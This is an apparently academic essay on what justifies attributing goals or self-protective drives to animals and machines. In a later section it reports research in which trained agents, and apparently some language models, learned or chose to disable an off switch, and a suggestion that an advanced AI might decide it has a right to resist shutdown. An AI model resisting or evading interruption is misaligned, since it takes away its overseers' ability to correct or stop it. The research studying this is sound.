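In his contribution to *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (1989), the ethologist David McFarland distinguished three ways a system can relate to a goal. A system *achieves* a goal if it registers that it has reached the goal and then behaves differently, although its surroundings largely determine how it gets there. An example is a robot that wanders at random and stops when it bumps into a charger. A system *seeks* a goal if it is built to tend towards some state without representing that state. A system is *goal-directed*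 only if it explicitly represents the state and that representation guides its behaviour.

A ball rolling in a bowl can be said to seek the bottom without being credited with a purpose, since it represents nothing. The same applies to the simple machines that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described in *Vehicles* (1984). One of them has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each side. Each sensor feeds the motor on its own side, and more light makes that motor run faster. A lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, so the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light fades, so it spends most of its time in dim places.

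Braitenberg predicted that people who watched this vehicle would call it a coward. If the builder crosses the two wires, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed, and observers would call it aggressive. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart, 2020) illustrates the two paths side by side, one leading away from the light and one towards it. The only difference between the two "characters" is which sensor connects to which motor. If the lamp is directly ahead of the coward, both wheels speed up equally and it may drive straight into the lamp it otherwise avoids.

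For Rosenblueth and colleagues, the light-avoiding vehicle should count as purposeful, because it supplies its own energy and keeps turning until it faces away from the lamp and both sensors read the same. In McFarland's terms, it only seeks the dark, because no part of it represents darkness. In a review of *Vehicles*, the statistician Shalizi describes Braitenberg's law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis", according to which it is easier to design a mechanism that does something than to work out how nature does it. An observer who had not seen the vehicle's wiring might easily explain its behaviour with a theory of its fears that was far more complicated than the wiring itself.

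McFarland doubted that scientists who study animals need the concept of goal-directed behaviour. Okasha reports that he extended this doubt to people, and thought natural selection had led them to believe falsely that their actions are goal-directed, apparently because he could not reconcile beliefs and desires with neuroscience. This scepticism does not apply well to machines, because we can find the memory location where an engineer stored a robot's destination, and check whether changing the stored number sends the robot somewhere else, without settling how brains represent anything.

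### Spoiling the food

Nobody can look up the stored number in an animal, so psychologists have to infer it from behaviour. In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action should be explained by belief and desire only if experiments show that it depends on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that result. After critics objected, Heyes and Dickinson defended the proposal in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). People find it so natural to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires that they will do it for a sunflower turning to the sun. Heyes and Dickinson argued that such an explanation is worth little until someone can say when it would be wrong.

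Their standard example is a rat that presses a lever for food. According to Edward Thorndike's theory, the food has merely strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing, and the rat has learned nothing about food as such. According to Edward Tolman's theory, the rat has learned that pressing brings food. Both theories predict that a hungry rat will press. An outcome-devaluation experiment separates them by making the food undesirable behind the lever's back, so to speak:

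1. A hungry rat learns to press the lever for food pellets. Some rats have only a few daily sessions, and others have many more.
2. The experimenter gives the rat pellets without any lever-pressing, then injects lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rat comes to dislike the pellets. Rats in a control group get the same pellets and the same injections, but on separate days, so they have no reason to connect the two.
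3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets come.

If Thorndike's theory is right, the rat should press as much as the control rats do, because it has never pressed the lever and then felt ill. If Tolman's is right, it should press less, because it can combine what it learned in the two steps. Withholding the pellets is essential, because a rat that received one after pressing could learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty. In *Stimulus control of habits*, for example, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as the controls when no pellets came, but less than the controls when pressing produced pellets again.

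Rats fit both theories at different times. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* that rats with moderate training press much less once the pellets are spoiled, while rats with extensive training usually carry on. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second habitual. Brain damage can shift a rat from one to the other. After damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, even extensively trained rats press less once the pellets are spoiled. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, nearer the front, even moderately trained rats keep pressing.

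Repetition alone doesn't produce habits. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) notes that a rat with free access to a lever can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. But when his group rewarded presses only during a 30-second tone, and only about half of the tones brought food, rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewards. Rats that earned food in every tone did form habits. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. He also found that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual action goal-directed again, so a habit seems to suppress the animal's knowledge of the goal rather than erase it.

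A failed test can also mislead. Heyes and Dickinson point out that thirst changes how hard a rat works for sugar water only if the rat has already had the chance to drink it while thirsty, so unchanged lever-pressing doesn't show that the rat isn't pursuing a goal. A machine could also pass the test without pursuing a goal. If a programmer gives a robot a table that reads "if hungry, press; if full, don't press", the robot will stop pressing when it is full, although the table contains no information about what pressing does. The test is therefore informative only when earlier training or programming did not already cover the change in value.

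Heyes and Dickinson's demand for a belief about causes is harder to meet. They describe a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal because it has learned that the signal predicts food, although it never needed to peck to get the food. The experimenter then changes the rule so that any peck cancels the food. The pigeon pecks and gets nothing until the signal loses its attraction and the pecking stops. The food then returns, the signal becomes attractive again, and the pigeon resumes pecking. One bird went through two full cycles in 40 trials.

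Colin Allen, who later co-wrote the reply to Omohundro's chapter, had suggested with Marc Bekoff that animals in such experiments might still believe that approaching brings food, perhaps because the food they do get is enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the timing doesn't fit this explanation, because the pigeon gets food by not pecking, and getting food is what makes it peck again.

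Okasha agrees with critics who find the causal requirement too strict. He thinks an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which of its actions causes which result. He prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no simpler explanation is feasible. One of his own examples shows how unreliable that standard can be. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, even losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to survey the route first. Their behaviour would have met the standard until experiments revealed that they follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

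### Stored values and look-ahead

The two kinds of lever-pressing have close counterparts in reinforcement learning. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that habits come from a *model-free* method and goal-directed actions from a *model-based* one. A model-free learner stores a single number, *Q*, for how well each action has tended to turn out in each situation. After acting, it compares the result with that number and moves the number part of the way towards it:

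*Q*(new) = *Q*(old) + α × (*r* + *V* − *Q*(old))

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, *V* is the value it has stored for its current situation, and α sets how fast it learns. If the pellet ends the episode, *V* is zero. In that case, with a pellet worth 10 and an α of 0.2, the value of pressing climbs from 0 to 2, then 3.6, then 4.88, and eventually gets close to 10.

Now suppose that illness lowers the worth of a pellet to −5. The model-free learner's stored value for pressing the lever is still 10, because it has not pressed the lever since. The learner has no record that this value came from pellets, so nothing in it connects the illness with the lever. If pressing produced pellets again, the value would fall to 7, 4.6, 2.68 and 1.14 over the first four presses, and would drop below zero only after the fifth.

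A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and calculates the action's value when it has to choose. It has a record that pressing leads to a pellet, looks up the pellet's current value, gets −5 and does not press. This takes more computation than using stored action values, and the amount rises steeply when many actions lead to many further situations. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain uses both methods and relies on whichever gives the less uncertain estimate. Model-based estimates lose accuracy with every step the learner has to simulate, while stored values become accurate only after long experience, which would explain why behaviour becomes habitual late in training.

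An animal can use both methods within a few seconds of each other. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Bernard Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. Once they were full, the rats still pressed the lever but were much less likely to go on to pull the chain. Drummond and Niv compare the rats to expert chess players, who in the middle of a game rely on a general sense of which positions are good, and calculate every relevant line only near the end.

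The same reasoning could apply to a robot that has learned to keep people away from its plug because being unplugged made it lose games. If someone made winning worthless to the robot while it was away from the plug, a model-based robot would have no further reason to guard the plug, while a model-free robot would keep guarding it until experience weakened the habit. Both protect themselves before the change, but only the model-based robot does so as a means to winning, which is what the five-step argument about the chess robot requires.

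### Acting for a reason without deliberating

A system may be able to have a goal without deliberating. In *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012), the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that people can act for reasons without deliberating first. Deliberating is a voluntary activity, and people do it for reasons, for instance because a decision is important. If acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, people would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. So some of what people do for reasons must come from processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary. Arpaly and Schroeder think that such processes are everywhere, and that deliberation is a valuable tool people use only some of the time.

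Everyday cases suggest that behaviour can be goal-directed without deliberation. A cook who has just heard that a guest is allergic to nuts may leave them out of a familiar recipe without stopping to weigh anything up. Drummond and Niv mention someone who has moved house and, while chatting in the car, turns towards the old address. Neither person deliberates, but only the cook shows the sensitivity that Heyes and Dickinson look for, because she acts on what she now knows and wants.

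In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley defends a similar view. She argues that an animal can have reasons for acting in one setting, such as dealing with its companions, without the general ability to use those reasons elsewhere. She does require that the animal be able to make mistakes, which excludes the ball in the bowl because there is nothing it could get wrong.

Arpaly and Schroeder's argument has a limit when applied to machines, because the regress starts only if the agent chooses to deliberate. A chess engine searches through possible moves before each turn because its program runs that way, without first deciding to search. Someone could therefore accept the argument about people and still insist that a system has a goal only if it compares predicted outcomes, voluntarily or not.

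Even that weaker requirement seems too strong. A program could store one fact, that pressing leads to a pellet, and one number, the present worth of a pellet. It presses whenever the number is positive, and it deletes the fact if pressing stops producing pellets. It never evaluates any other action, so it has no outcomes to compare. But it would stop pressing if the pellets lost their worth or if pressing no longer produced them, so it would meet both of Heyes and Dickinson's conditions without deliberating. Some people will take the program's simplicity as a reason to distrust the test rather than to credit the program with a belief. Still, what the program does depends on the result of its action in a way that the vehicle's turning does not.

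### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each standard to five cases. The chess engine is an ordinary program that searches through moves on the board and has no model of power plugs or people.

| Case | Purpose as feedback | McFarland's terms | Depends on a belief about causes and a desire | Deliberates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No, because gravity supplies the energy | Seeks the bottom | No | No |
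| Thermostat | Yes | Goal-directed, if its setting counts as a representation | No, though it responds to a new setting | No |
| Light-avoiding vehicle | Yes, without prediction | Seeks dim places | No | No |
| Habit-trained rat | Yes for reaching the lever, doubtful for getting food | Achieves food, but no representation of food guides the press | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, with prediction | Goal-directed | Yes, as far ahead as it searches | Yes |

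The accounts disagree most about the vehicle. Okasha observes that biologists and philosophers in the feedback tradition count an insect's flight towards light as a clear case of goal-directed behaviour, while researchers on animal minds use it as their standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed. Both groups agree about what the insect does, and much of their disagreement is about whether "goal" should mean a state that behaviour reliably reaches or something inside the animal that explains the behaviour.

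The thermostat adjusts when its goal changes. If someone turns the dial down, it stops heating at once, whereas the habit-trained rat keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat. But the thermostat doesn't adjust when the effects of its actions change. If an electrician rewires it so that its "heat" signal turns on a cooler, a cold room will make it send that signal, which makes the room colder, and it will keep sending it. The pigeon, by contrast, stops pecking for a while. So on these accounts, more complex systems aren't always more goal-directed, and the rat's behaviour can be less goal-directed than the thermostat's in one respect even though the rat is a far more capable learner.

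The chess engine only partly passes. Suppose a programmer changes the rules so that stalemate, normally a draw, counts as a win for the player who forces it. Near the end of a game, the engine's search reaches stalemates, so it starts aiming for them immediately. Earlier in the game, it relies on stored estimates of which positions are promising, and those reflect the old rules until someone adjusts or retrains them. Until then, the engine, much like Balleine's rats, adapts its last few steps to the change but not its earlier ones.

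The thermostat has the goal of a warm room by the feedback account, and arguably by McFarland's, but that does not make it protect itself. It would fail to reach that goal if someone unplugged it, yet it does not sense the plug and can only switch the heating on or off.

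## Self-protective behaviour in insects, robots and simple learners

### The fly's jump

Four years before Omohundro described the actions of insects as completely pre-programmed, high-speed film had already cast doubt on that description. The older view of insect escape centred on the giant fibres, a pair of large nerve cells that connect a fly's brain to the circuits for its legs and wings. One impulse in a giant fibre is normally enough to make the fly jump. The review *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance* explains that biologists traditionally regarded such escapes as stereotyped and attributed variation in their timing or direction to noise.

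In *Visually Mediated Motor Planning in the Escape Response of Drosophila*, Card and Dickinson (2008) dropped a black disk, 14 centimetres across, towards fruit flies standing one at a time on a platform five millimetres wide. They filmed each fly at 5,400 frames per second. Ninety-six per cent of the flies jumped, taking off on average 215 milliseconds after the disk began to fall. They jumped backwards if the disk came from in front and forwards if it came from behind. If it came from the side, they jumped about halfway between straight ahead and directly away.

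The flies set this direction with their legs, not their wings. When the experimenters removed the wings of 36 flies, 35 still jumped, mostly in the same directions as intact flies. The film showed that about 200 milliseconds before takeoff, a fly starts to step and lean, which shifts its centre of mass relative to its middle pair of legs. When those legs straighten, they push the body away from the disk. A clear windshield between the disk and the fly made no difference, so the flies could aim by sight alone.

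A fly's preparatory movements depended on its starting posture. When the disk came from in front, a fly with its weight too far forward moved its middle legs a long way forward, while a fly with its weight further back moved its legs only slightly, and backward. For each direction of threat, the movements seemed to converge on one target position. Eight of the 147 flies prepared but never took off. Five of these moved their legs and wings, and three moved only their legs. Card and Dickinson conclude that flies plan the direction of a jump, and note that scientists consider motor planning a hallmark of the vertebrate cortex. *Synaptic gradients transform object location to action* later confirmed that the shift in posture determines the direction of takeoff.

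"Planning" means much less here than it did for the chess robot. The fly could produce these results without predicting what would happen if it stayed put or comparing one jump with another. In Card and Dickinson's own model, separate movements have different thresholds. A weak signal moves the front and back legs, a stronger one moves the middle legs and then the wings, and only a very strong one triggers the jump. A fly built this way would sometimes prepare to jump and then not do so, without having decided to wait.

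The influence of posture doesn't refute Omohundro's description either, if the fly's sense of its own legs counts as part of its present input. A large enough table, with an entry for every combination of disk position and posture, could produce the same movements. A system with no memory would fail earlier, because it couldn't detect from a single image that a disk is growing, but a memory lasting a fraction of a second would be enough for that.

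The target position might be a represented goal in McFarland's sense, but a mechanism that merely tended towards that position would look the same on film. In either case the goal would be a posture, not safety. Card and Dickinson mention a bird, the painted redstart, that hunts by triggering this escape response and flushing flies into the air. The flies jump even though jumping makes them easier for the redstart to catch.

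### After the shadow has passed

Other defensive behaviour in flies fits the stimulus-response description less well, because it depends on the fly's own condition as well as on what it sees. According to the review *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, flies that are walking slowly when a threat appears are more likely to freeze than to flee. Flies normally approach light, but they may start to avoid it if an experimenter clips or glues their wings, perhaps because a fly that cannot take off is easy prey in the light.

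The clearest evidence of a lasting internal state comes from Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State*. They shut flies in an arena and repeatedly passed a shadow overhead. The flies ran faster and hopped more, in a graded way, and sometimes froze. The shadows also drove flies off their food, even though, as Gibson told Vice, the flies were starving. When the shadows stopped, the flies took some time to return to it, and took longer after more shadows.

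This delay is hard to explain without memory. Once the shadows stop, a fly that has seen many of them faces much the same scene as a fly that has seen few. If a fly's action depended only on its present input, both flies should return to the food equally soon. More shadows might have left a fly further from the food or more tired, but the simpler explanation is that the shadows changed something inside it that took time to wear off.

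Gibson and colleagues could model the results with a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each shadow and drains away over time. Suppose, using invented figures, that each shadow adds 10 units, a tenth of the total drains away every second, and a fly returns to its food when fewer than 5 units remain. After one shadow, the fly returns in about 7 seconds. After three shadows a second apart, the level climbs from 10 to 19 to 27.1, and the fly stays away for about 16 seconds. Such a memory would be useful wherever one danger makes another more likely. *Animal emotion* gives the example of an animal entering an area with many predators.

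Neal Miller's argument for intermediate variables gives little support to a drive here, because the experiment used only one kind of trigger. The case for the state depends on its persistence. But in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) found that other kinds of trigger have similar effects. They put single male flies in round arenas one centimetre across and measured how much each fly walked and how closely it kept to the wall. Rodent researchers usually interpret staying near the wall as a sign of anxiety. One day of isolation and hunger on a vibrating platform increased both measures, and a day with food and company reversed the change. Heat and electric shocks to the feet also increased both.

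But the two measures did not always change together. Flies deprived of sleep during the day kept closer to the wall but walked roughly as much as before. Males that had mated and then spent two days without females walked more but kept no closer to the wall. These results fit Robert Hinde's doubts about single drives and suggest that a stressed fly has at least two internal variables.

The fruit fly probably has need-like internal states. They build up with threat or deprivation, affect several behaviours, and subside when conditions improve. Unlike hunger, the state in the shadow experiment fades with time, presumably even if a predator is still motionless nearby. Nobody has shown that the fly represents its own survival as a goal, and Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions* quotes Gibson as saying that the work cannot reveal whether flies have feelings.

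The fly protects itself partly through states that resemble a drive in the psychologists' sense. Its behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a machine without such states would protect itself, although Omohundro chose insects as examples of self-protection in very simple systems.

### A hot processor and a flat battery

For machines, an engineer can identify the mechanism from the design. A laptop cools its processor by thermal throttling. When a sensor detects that the chip is above a set temperature, a control circuit lowers the clock speed and usually the voltage. The heat from switching is roughly proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so lowering both by 20 per cent cuts this heat to 0.8³ of its former level, or about half.

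The processor meets part of the definition of a drive. Its temperature rises with the need to cool down and falls when the machine has met that need. Temperature can also control several responses. As it rises, the fan speeds up, then the chip slows down, and finally the computer switches itself off. But each response follows from the sensor reading and a threshold, so calling the temperature a drive adds nothing to a description of the circuit. Like a thermostat's setting, the stored limit may count as a represented goal, though it represents a temperature and not the machine's survival.

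The emergency switch-off also shows that staying intact is different from staying on. The chess robot needs both. The computer protects its hardware by shutting down, even when it is about to win a chess game. A machine that protected itself only for the sake of chess would instead weigh the value of that game against the risk of damage.

In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, the computer scientist Robert Fisher writes that he is fairly confident his vacuum cleaner has no fear of dying, although "something in its small brain" makes it want to stay alive. He sees no panic in its practical return to the charging station.

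Fisher's "want" is easier to defend than it may seem, because the cleaner, like the battery robot, has a need-like internal state. It is a clearer example than the processor's state, since a low charge interrupts the cleaning and keeps the robot at its charger until the battery recovers. The robot need not represent a goal to do this. A simple cleaner can follow an infrared signal from its charger without storing the charger's location, while a cleaner with a map can store the location and steer towards it. If someone moved the charger while the robot with the map was working, it might drive to the old location first.

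Neither robot's recharging has to be a means to cleaning. A cleaner with a fixed rule for low charge would still return to its charger if the owner cancelled all future cleaning, much as the habit-trained rat presses a lever for food it no longer wants. The cleaner also does nothing to stop the owner from pressing the off button, because nothing in its program connects the button with its charge.

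Fisher thinks that engineers should build self-preservation into advanced machines, because collisions, overheating and electrical faults waste money and knowledge. He distinguishes this from a fear of death, which would require the machine to have feelings and might stop it from doing the right thing. A machine with a reliable backup would also lose less by being switched off. But he does not think that good engineering removes every danger. An advanced AI, which would be much closer to the chess robot than to the vacuum cleaner, might work out that people were about to turn it off and conclude, without any fear, that it had a right to resist.

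### Learning to avoid an interruption

Self-protection is more surprising when an agent learns it through trial and error than when someone builds it in. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay inside, although its owner still wants the boxes carried in. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch for the same reason. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that it is easy to install an off switch but difficult to train an agent that does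 not learn to avoid being switched off.

One term in the learning rule can determine whether a learner picks up this habit. A model-free learner that discounts future rewards adjusts an action's stored value towards *r* + γ*V*, the reward plus the discounted value of the situation it has reached. In Q-learning, *V* is the highest stored value of any action available there, while in Sarsa it is the stored value of the action the learner takes next.

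An invented example shows the difference. A robot can collect a reward of 1 once it has reached a goal. The discount is 0.9 per step, so the reward is worth 0.9 from one step away, 0.81 from two and 0.73 from three. A short route takes three steps. A detour takes five, so the reward is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, by that route. Half the time, when the robot is one step along the short route, an operator makes it stand still until the trial ends. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as replacing the robot's own action, so the learning rule records that the robot stood still, whatever it had been about to do.

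| Method | Value of the short route | Value of the detour | Route it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73 | 0.59 | Short route |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × (½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0) = 0.36 | 0.59 | Detour |

In Q-learning, the wasted trials lower only the value of standing still. Walking on keeps its value of 0.81, and since the rule uses the best available action, the interruptions never affect the value of the short route. Sarsa averages over what really happens at that spot. Half the time the next action is a useful step worth 0.81, and half the time it is a forced halt worth nothing. (These figures ignore the random moves that both methods make in order to explore.)

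Sarsa ends up following the same inequality as the chess robot, which guards its plug whenever *pV* > *c*. Here *V*, the value at stake, is 0.73, and *c*, the loss from taking the detour, is 0.73 − 0.59, or 0.14. Sarsa should therefore take the detour whenever the chance of interruption is above about 19 per cent. This supports Omohundro's claim that self-protection extends beyond systems that deliberate, because the learner has no model of the operator and never calculates what an interruption would do.

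But the two methods have the same reward and discount, and only Sarsa learns to avoid the operator. A goal is therefore not enough to produce this behaviour, even in a learner that could benefit from it. Orseau and Armstrong also show that a small change to Sarsa removes the behaviour. In their safe version, *V* comes from an action the learner would have chosen itself, even if the operator has just forced a different one. In the example, this would bring the value of the short route back to 0.73.

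"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible, which means that bias from the interruptions disappears in the long run and the learner behaves as though nobody would interrupt it again. The proof assumes a finite environment in which the learner can get from any situation to any other and keeps trying every action. The operator also cannot interrupt every time from the start, because the learner would then never find out what would have happened without the interruption.

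The result depends heavily on treating interruptions as replaced actions. Suppose the operator instead cuts the power, which ends the trial, and the learning rule records that the robot tried to walk on. Q-learning would also learn that walking on fails half the time. It would value the short route at 0.36 and take the detour. So whether Q-learning avoids being switched off depends on how an engineer connects the switch to the learning rule.

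Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised planning agent that learns to do well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present it as a counterexample to the concern, which they trace to Omohundro and Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. It shows that a highly intelligent agent with a reward need not resist. But the proof covers only interruptions that work by replacing the agent's actions, so it gives no reason to expect the chess robot to ignore a roboticist who, in its model, is walking towards a plug.

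The Sarsa robot has neither a need-like internal state nor a represented goal. The 0.36 is a record of past results. It does not build up as the operator approaches, and it contains no information about operators, halts or goals. Unlike the chess robot, a Sarsa robot that always chose the higher value would keep avoiding the short route even if the operator left for good. It would need to make occasional random moves to learn that the danger was gone.

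### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind soon tested the same contrast with neural networks. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), they built a set of small environments in which an agent moves around a grid. In one, the shortest path to the goal crosses a tile where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the grid disables this interruption, but reaching it takes extra steps. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, for up to 100 steps.

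The direct path takes eight steps and the path over the button takes twelve. If the agent takes the direct path, it scores 42 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29. If it presses the button, it scores 38 every time, so the reward strongly favours pressing it. The designers wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, so they judged it by a separate measure, hidden from the agent, that counts only the uninterrupted episodes. By that measure the direct path is better, 42 to 38.

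Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C, which learns from the results of its own behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. As the theory predicts, Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not. But this held only after the researchers changed Rainbow to learn from the action the interruption imposed instead of the action the agent had proposed.

The A2C result fits Omohundro's argument better than his insect example does. The trained network had no memory, and the probability of each move depended only on the grid in front of it, so it was close to a pure stimulus-response system. It still learned to disable an off switch, though nobody had told it to protect itself. Its design includes nothing like an internal need, and it could press the button that disables the switch without any representation of being switched off. Any weighing of results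 happened during training, which is why it matters whether the goal belongs to the agent or to the process that shaped it.

In 2026, two groups gave versions of this grid to language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, showed four models a text version without explaining its rules or purpose. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, averaged 41.27 on the hidden measure, close to the 42 points for the direct path. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect, and when it got stuck there, it concluded that it must have picked the object up. It therefore seemed to accept interruption perfectly without recognising it. Two GPT models scored below zero on both measures, which indicates that they often failed to reach the goal. These scores do not show how the models would treat an interruption that they understood.

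Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, told the models the layout and what the actions did, but not which behaviour counted as safe. Under ordinary prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically took the twelve-step path that crosses the button. It wrote out its whole route in advance, and one of the prompts was a fixed instruction with no feedback from earlier attempts, so it cannot have learned the detour as a habit on this grid. Gemini 3 Flash showed no such consistent pattern.

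Claude may have worked out that pressing the button made the goal easier to reach, which would be the chess robot's reason for guarding its plug. Or it may have treated a button on a map as something to press. An experimenter could test these explanations by adding a second button that requires the same four-step detour but does nothing, or by lowering the chance of interruption until the detour is no longer worthwhile. Under Gallego's rules, if a failed episode still loses 100 points, a model that only maximised its expected score should stop pressing the button once that chance falls below about 3 per cent.

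Gallego then gave Claude a one-bit warning whenever it stepped on the button, and let it write rules for its next attempts. Claude soon took the eight-step path every time, and still did when half of the harmless steps also produced false warnings. One of its rules was to "avoid cell B: it is a dangerous hazard". A model that follows this rule leaves its off switch working, but the rule contains nothing about letting people interrupt the model.

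## When behaviour justifies attributing a drive or a goal

An observer who has only a machine's behaviour to go on, and wants to credit it with a drive to protect itself, can argue like this:

1. The system preserves itself against many different threats.
2. Treating it as having a drive to protect itself predicts this behaviour better than rival descriptions do.
3. A system has the states that best predict its behaviour.
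4. So the system has a drive to protect itself.

The argument works as well with "goal" in place of "drive", but the two versions need different evidence. If a robot has a protective drive in the psychologists' sense, one threat should make it more careful about others. If it has the goal of staying intact, it should give up a precaution that has stopped working and look for another. A robot could do either without the other. Omohundro uses "drive" for a tendency that most machines with goals would have, and nobody can establish that by watching one machine.

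### Threats to what?

A single protective effect is weak evidence of a drive. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak has no drive to protect itself, and the gas would not stop a repairer who wore a mask. Protection against many kinds of threat is better evidence, because a single accidental effect is unlikely to provide it.

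But a builder can add varied protective responses one at a time. A laptop may have separate circuits to deal with heat, power surges and a nearly flat battery, and still be ruined by spilled coffee. Better evidence comes from how a system handles threats that neither its design nor its history prepared it for. Suppose a robot has learned to avoid ten kinds of danger, and an experimenter adds ten new ones. If the robot has only ten learned reflexes, it should fail nearly all the new tests, whereas a robot with the goal of staying intact should pass most of them, provided it recognises the danger. Failure is therefore weaker evidence than success, since a robot with that goal might fail because it didn't recognise the danger.

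The word "itself" is harder to define, especially for software. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, point out that AI agents can copy, split and merge. They imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection. If all seventeen shut down when the job is finished, an observer could say that seventeen agents ended without resisting, or that one agent survived and shut down the copies it no longer needed. The observer has to decide before the test whether to track the hardware, a running program, the model's weights or something else, because almost every system preserves something, and an observer who chooses afterwards can pick whatever was preserved.

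### Predicting a system by treating it as rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* calculates the system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of physics. An observer who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will work as designed, as people do when they set an alarm clock. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

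In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined a contest between a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle and a human who overhears one side of a phone call. The human learns from the call that someone is coming home early with the boss and has been asked to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop outside within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, so the human's success looks to it like a miracle. Dennett concluded, as reproduced on Lancaster University's course page *The intentional stance*, that human affairs contain patterns that persist despite physical disturbances, and that we describe these patterns when we talk about beliefs and desires.

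Researchers who study AI agents use the stance for the same practical reason. *Trilemma* (2026), which examines how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends its talk of agents deceiving one another on the grounds that someone who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who does not. This involves no claim that the agent has mental states like a human's. Similarly, if the robot spends an hour guarding its plug and backing up its memory, attributing to it a goal of staying intact helps us predict what it will do when someone approaches with a screwdriver, while a list of its movements does not.

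Such attributions may be too easy to make. A rock on a hillside behaves as though it wanted to stay put and believed that lying still was the way to do it. Dennett raised this problem himself, using a lectern as his example. He answered that the intentional stance adds no predictive power in such a case, because anyone who knows that a lectern is a heavy piece of furniture already expects it to stay where it is. *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post critical of Dennett, objects that this answer assumes an audience that does not already see purposes in everything.

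The objection is harder to dismiss because the Martian can predict people from physics alone. The stance would then add no predictive power for people either, and they would seem to have no better claim to goals than lecterns do. Dennett replied that the Martian would miss something real. The car arrives whether the traffic is light or heavy and whichever shop sells the wine, and only someone who thinks of the driver as wanting to get home can see what these different sequences of physical events have in common. This reply does not apply to the rock, which stays put for the same physical reason every time.

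In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Leonard Dung says that a system has goals in a minimal sense if there are states that it aims for in many kinds of situation and maintains when something disturbs it. "Aims for" means only that attributing the goal helps people to predict, understand or control the system. A table has no goals in this sense because it doesn't move, and a pocket calculator has none because there is no state it keeps seeking out. A bacterium does, since it reliably avoids harmful stimuli, and so do chess programs. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly distinguish a sponge larva, which swims towards light and dodges threats, from a grain of sand that a current carries along a similar path. Only the larva uses information and its own energy to get somewhere.

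Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds that a goal should unify behaviours that have no mechanism in common. An animal looks for food in many ways, each with its own sensory trigger, and physiologists are unlikely to find anything that all these behaviours share and the animal's other behaviours lack. A single mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it unifies nothing that the mechanism doesn't already unify. Dennett was nevertheless willing to say that a thermostat closes its switch because it wants the room to be at 65 degrees.

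The laptop is a harder case for Bennett, because its protective circuits may have nothing in common except that they protect it. Yet someone with a list of the circuits can predict all its self-protective behaviour. Someone who credits it with a goal gains nothing, or wrongly expects it to do something about the coffee. Attributing a goal is therefore justified only if it correctly predicts behaviours that the list does not cover, as well as unifying the known ones.

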